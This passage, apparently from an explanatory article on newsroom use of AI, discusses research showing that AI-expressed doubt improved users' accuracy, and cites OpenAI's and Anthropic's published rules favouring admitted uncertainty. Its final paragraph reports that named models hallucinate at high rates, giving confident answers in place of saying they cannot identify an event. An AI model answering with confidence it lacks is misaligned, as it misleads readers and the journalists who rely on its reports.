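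Some loss of trust in AI answers can be a good thing. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. The study did not test the word "unidentified" in a news report, so a newsroom should test its wording on readers. It could show one group a draft with exact but wrong details, another a broader version and a third a plain refusal, then ask what each group believes and would share.

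OpenAI and Anthropic already have published rules that favour admitting doubt. In its announcement of the research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI cites its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under those rules, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge when it lacks knowledge and convey no more confidence than it has.

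The high hallucination rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience show that the models don't follow these rules consistently. A newsroom that uses either model should therefore include "unidentified" in its forms and checks instead of relying on the model to report that it can't identify an event.
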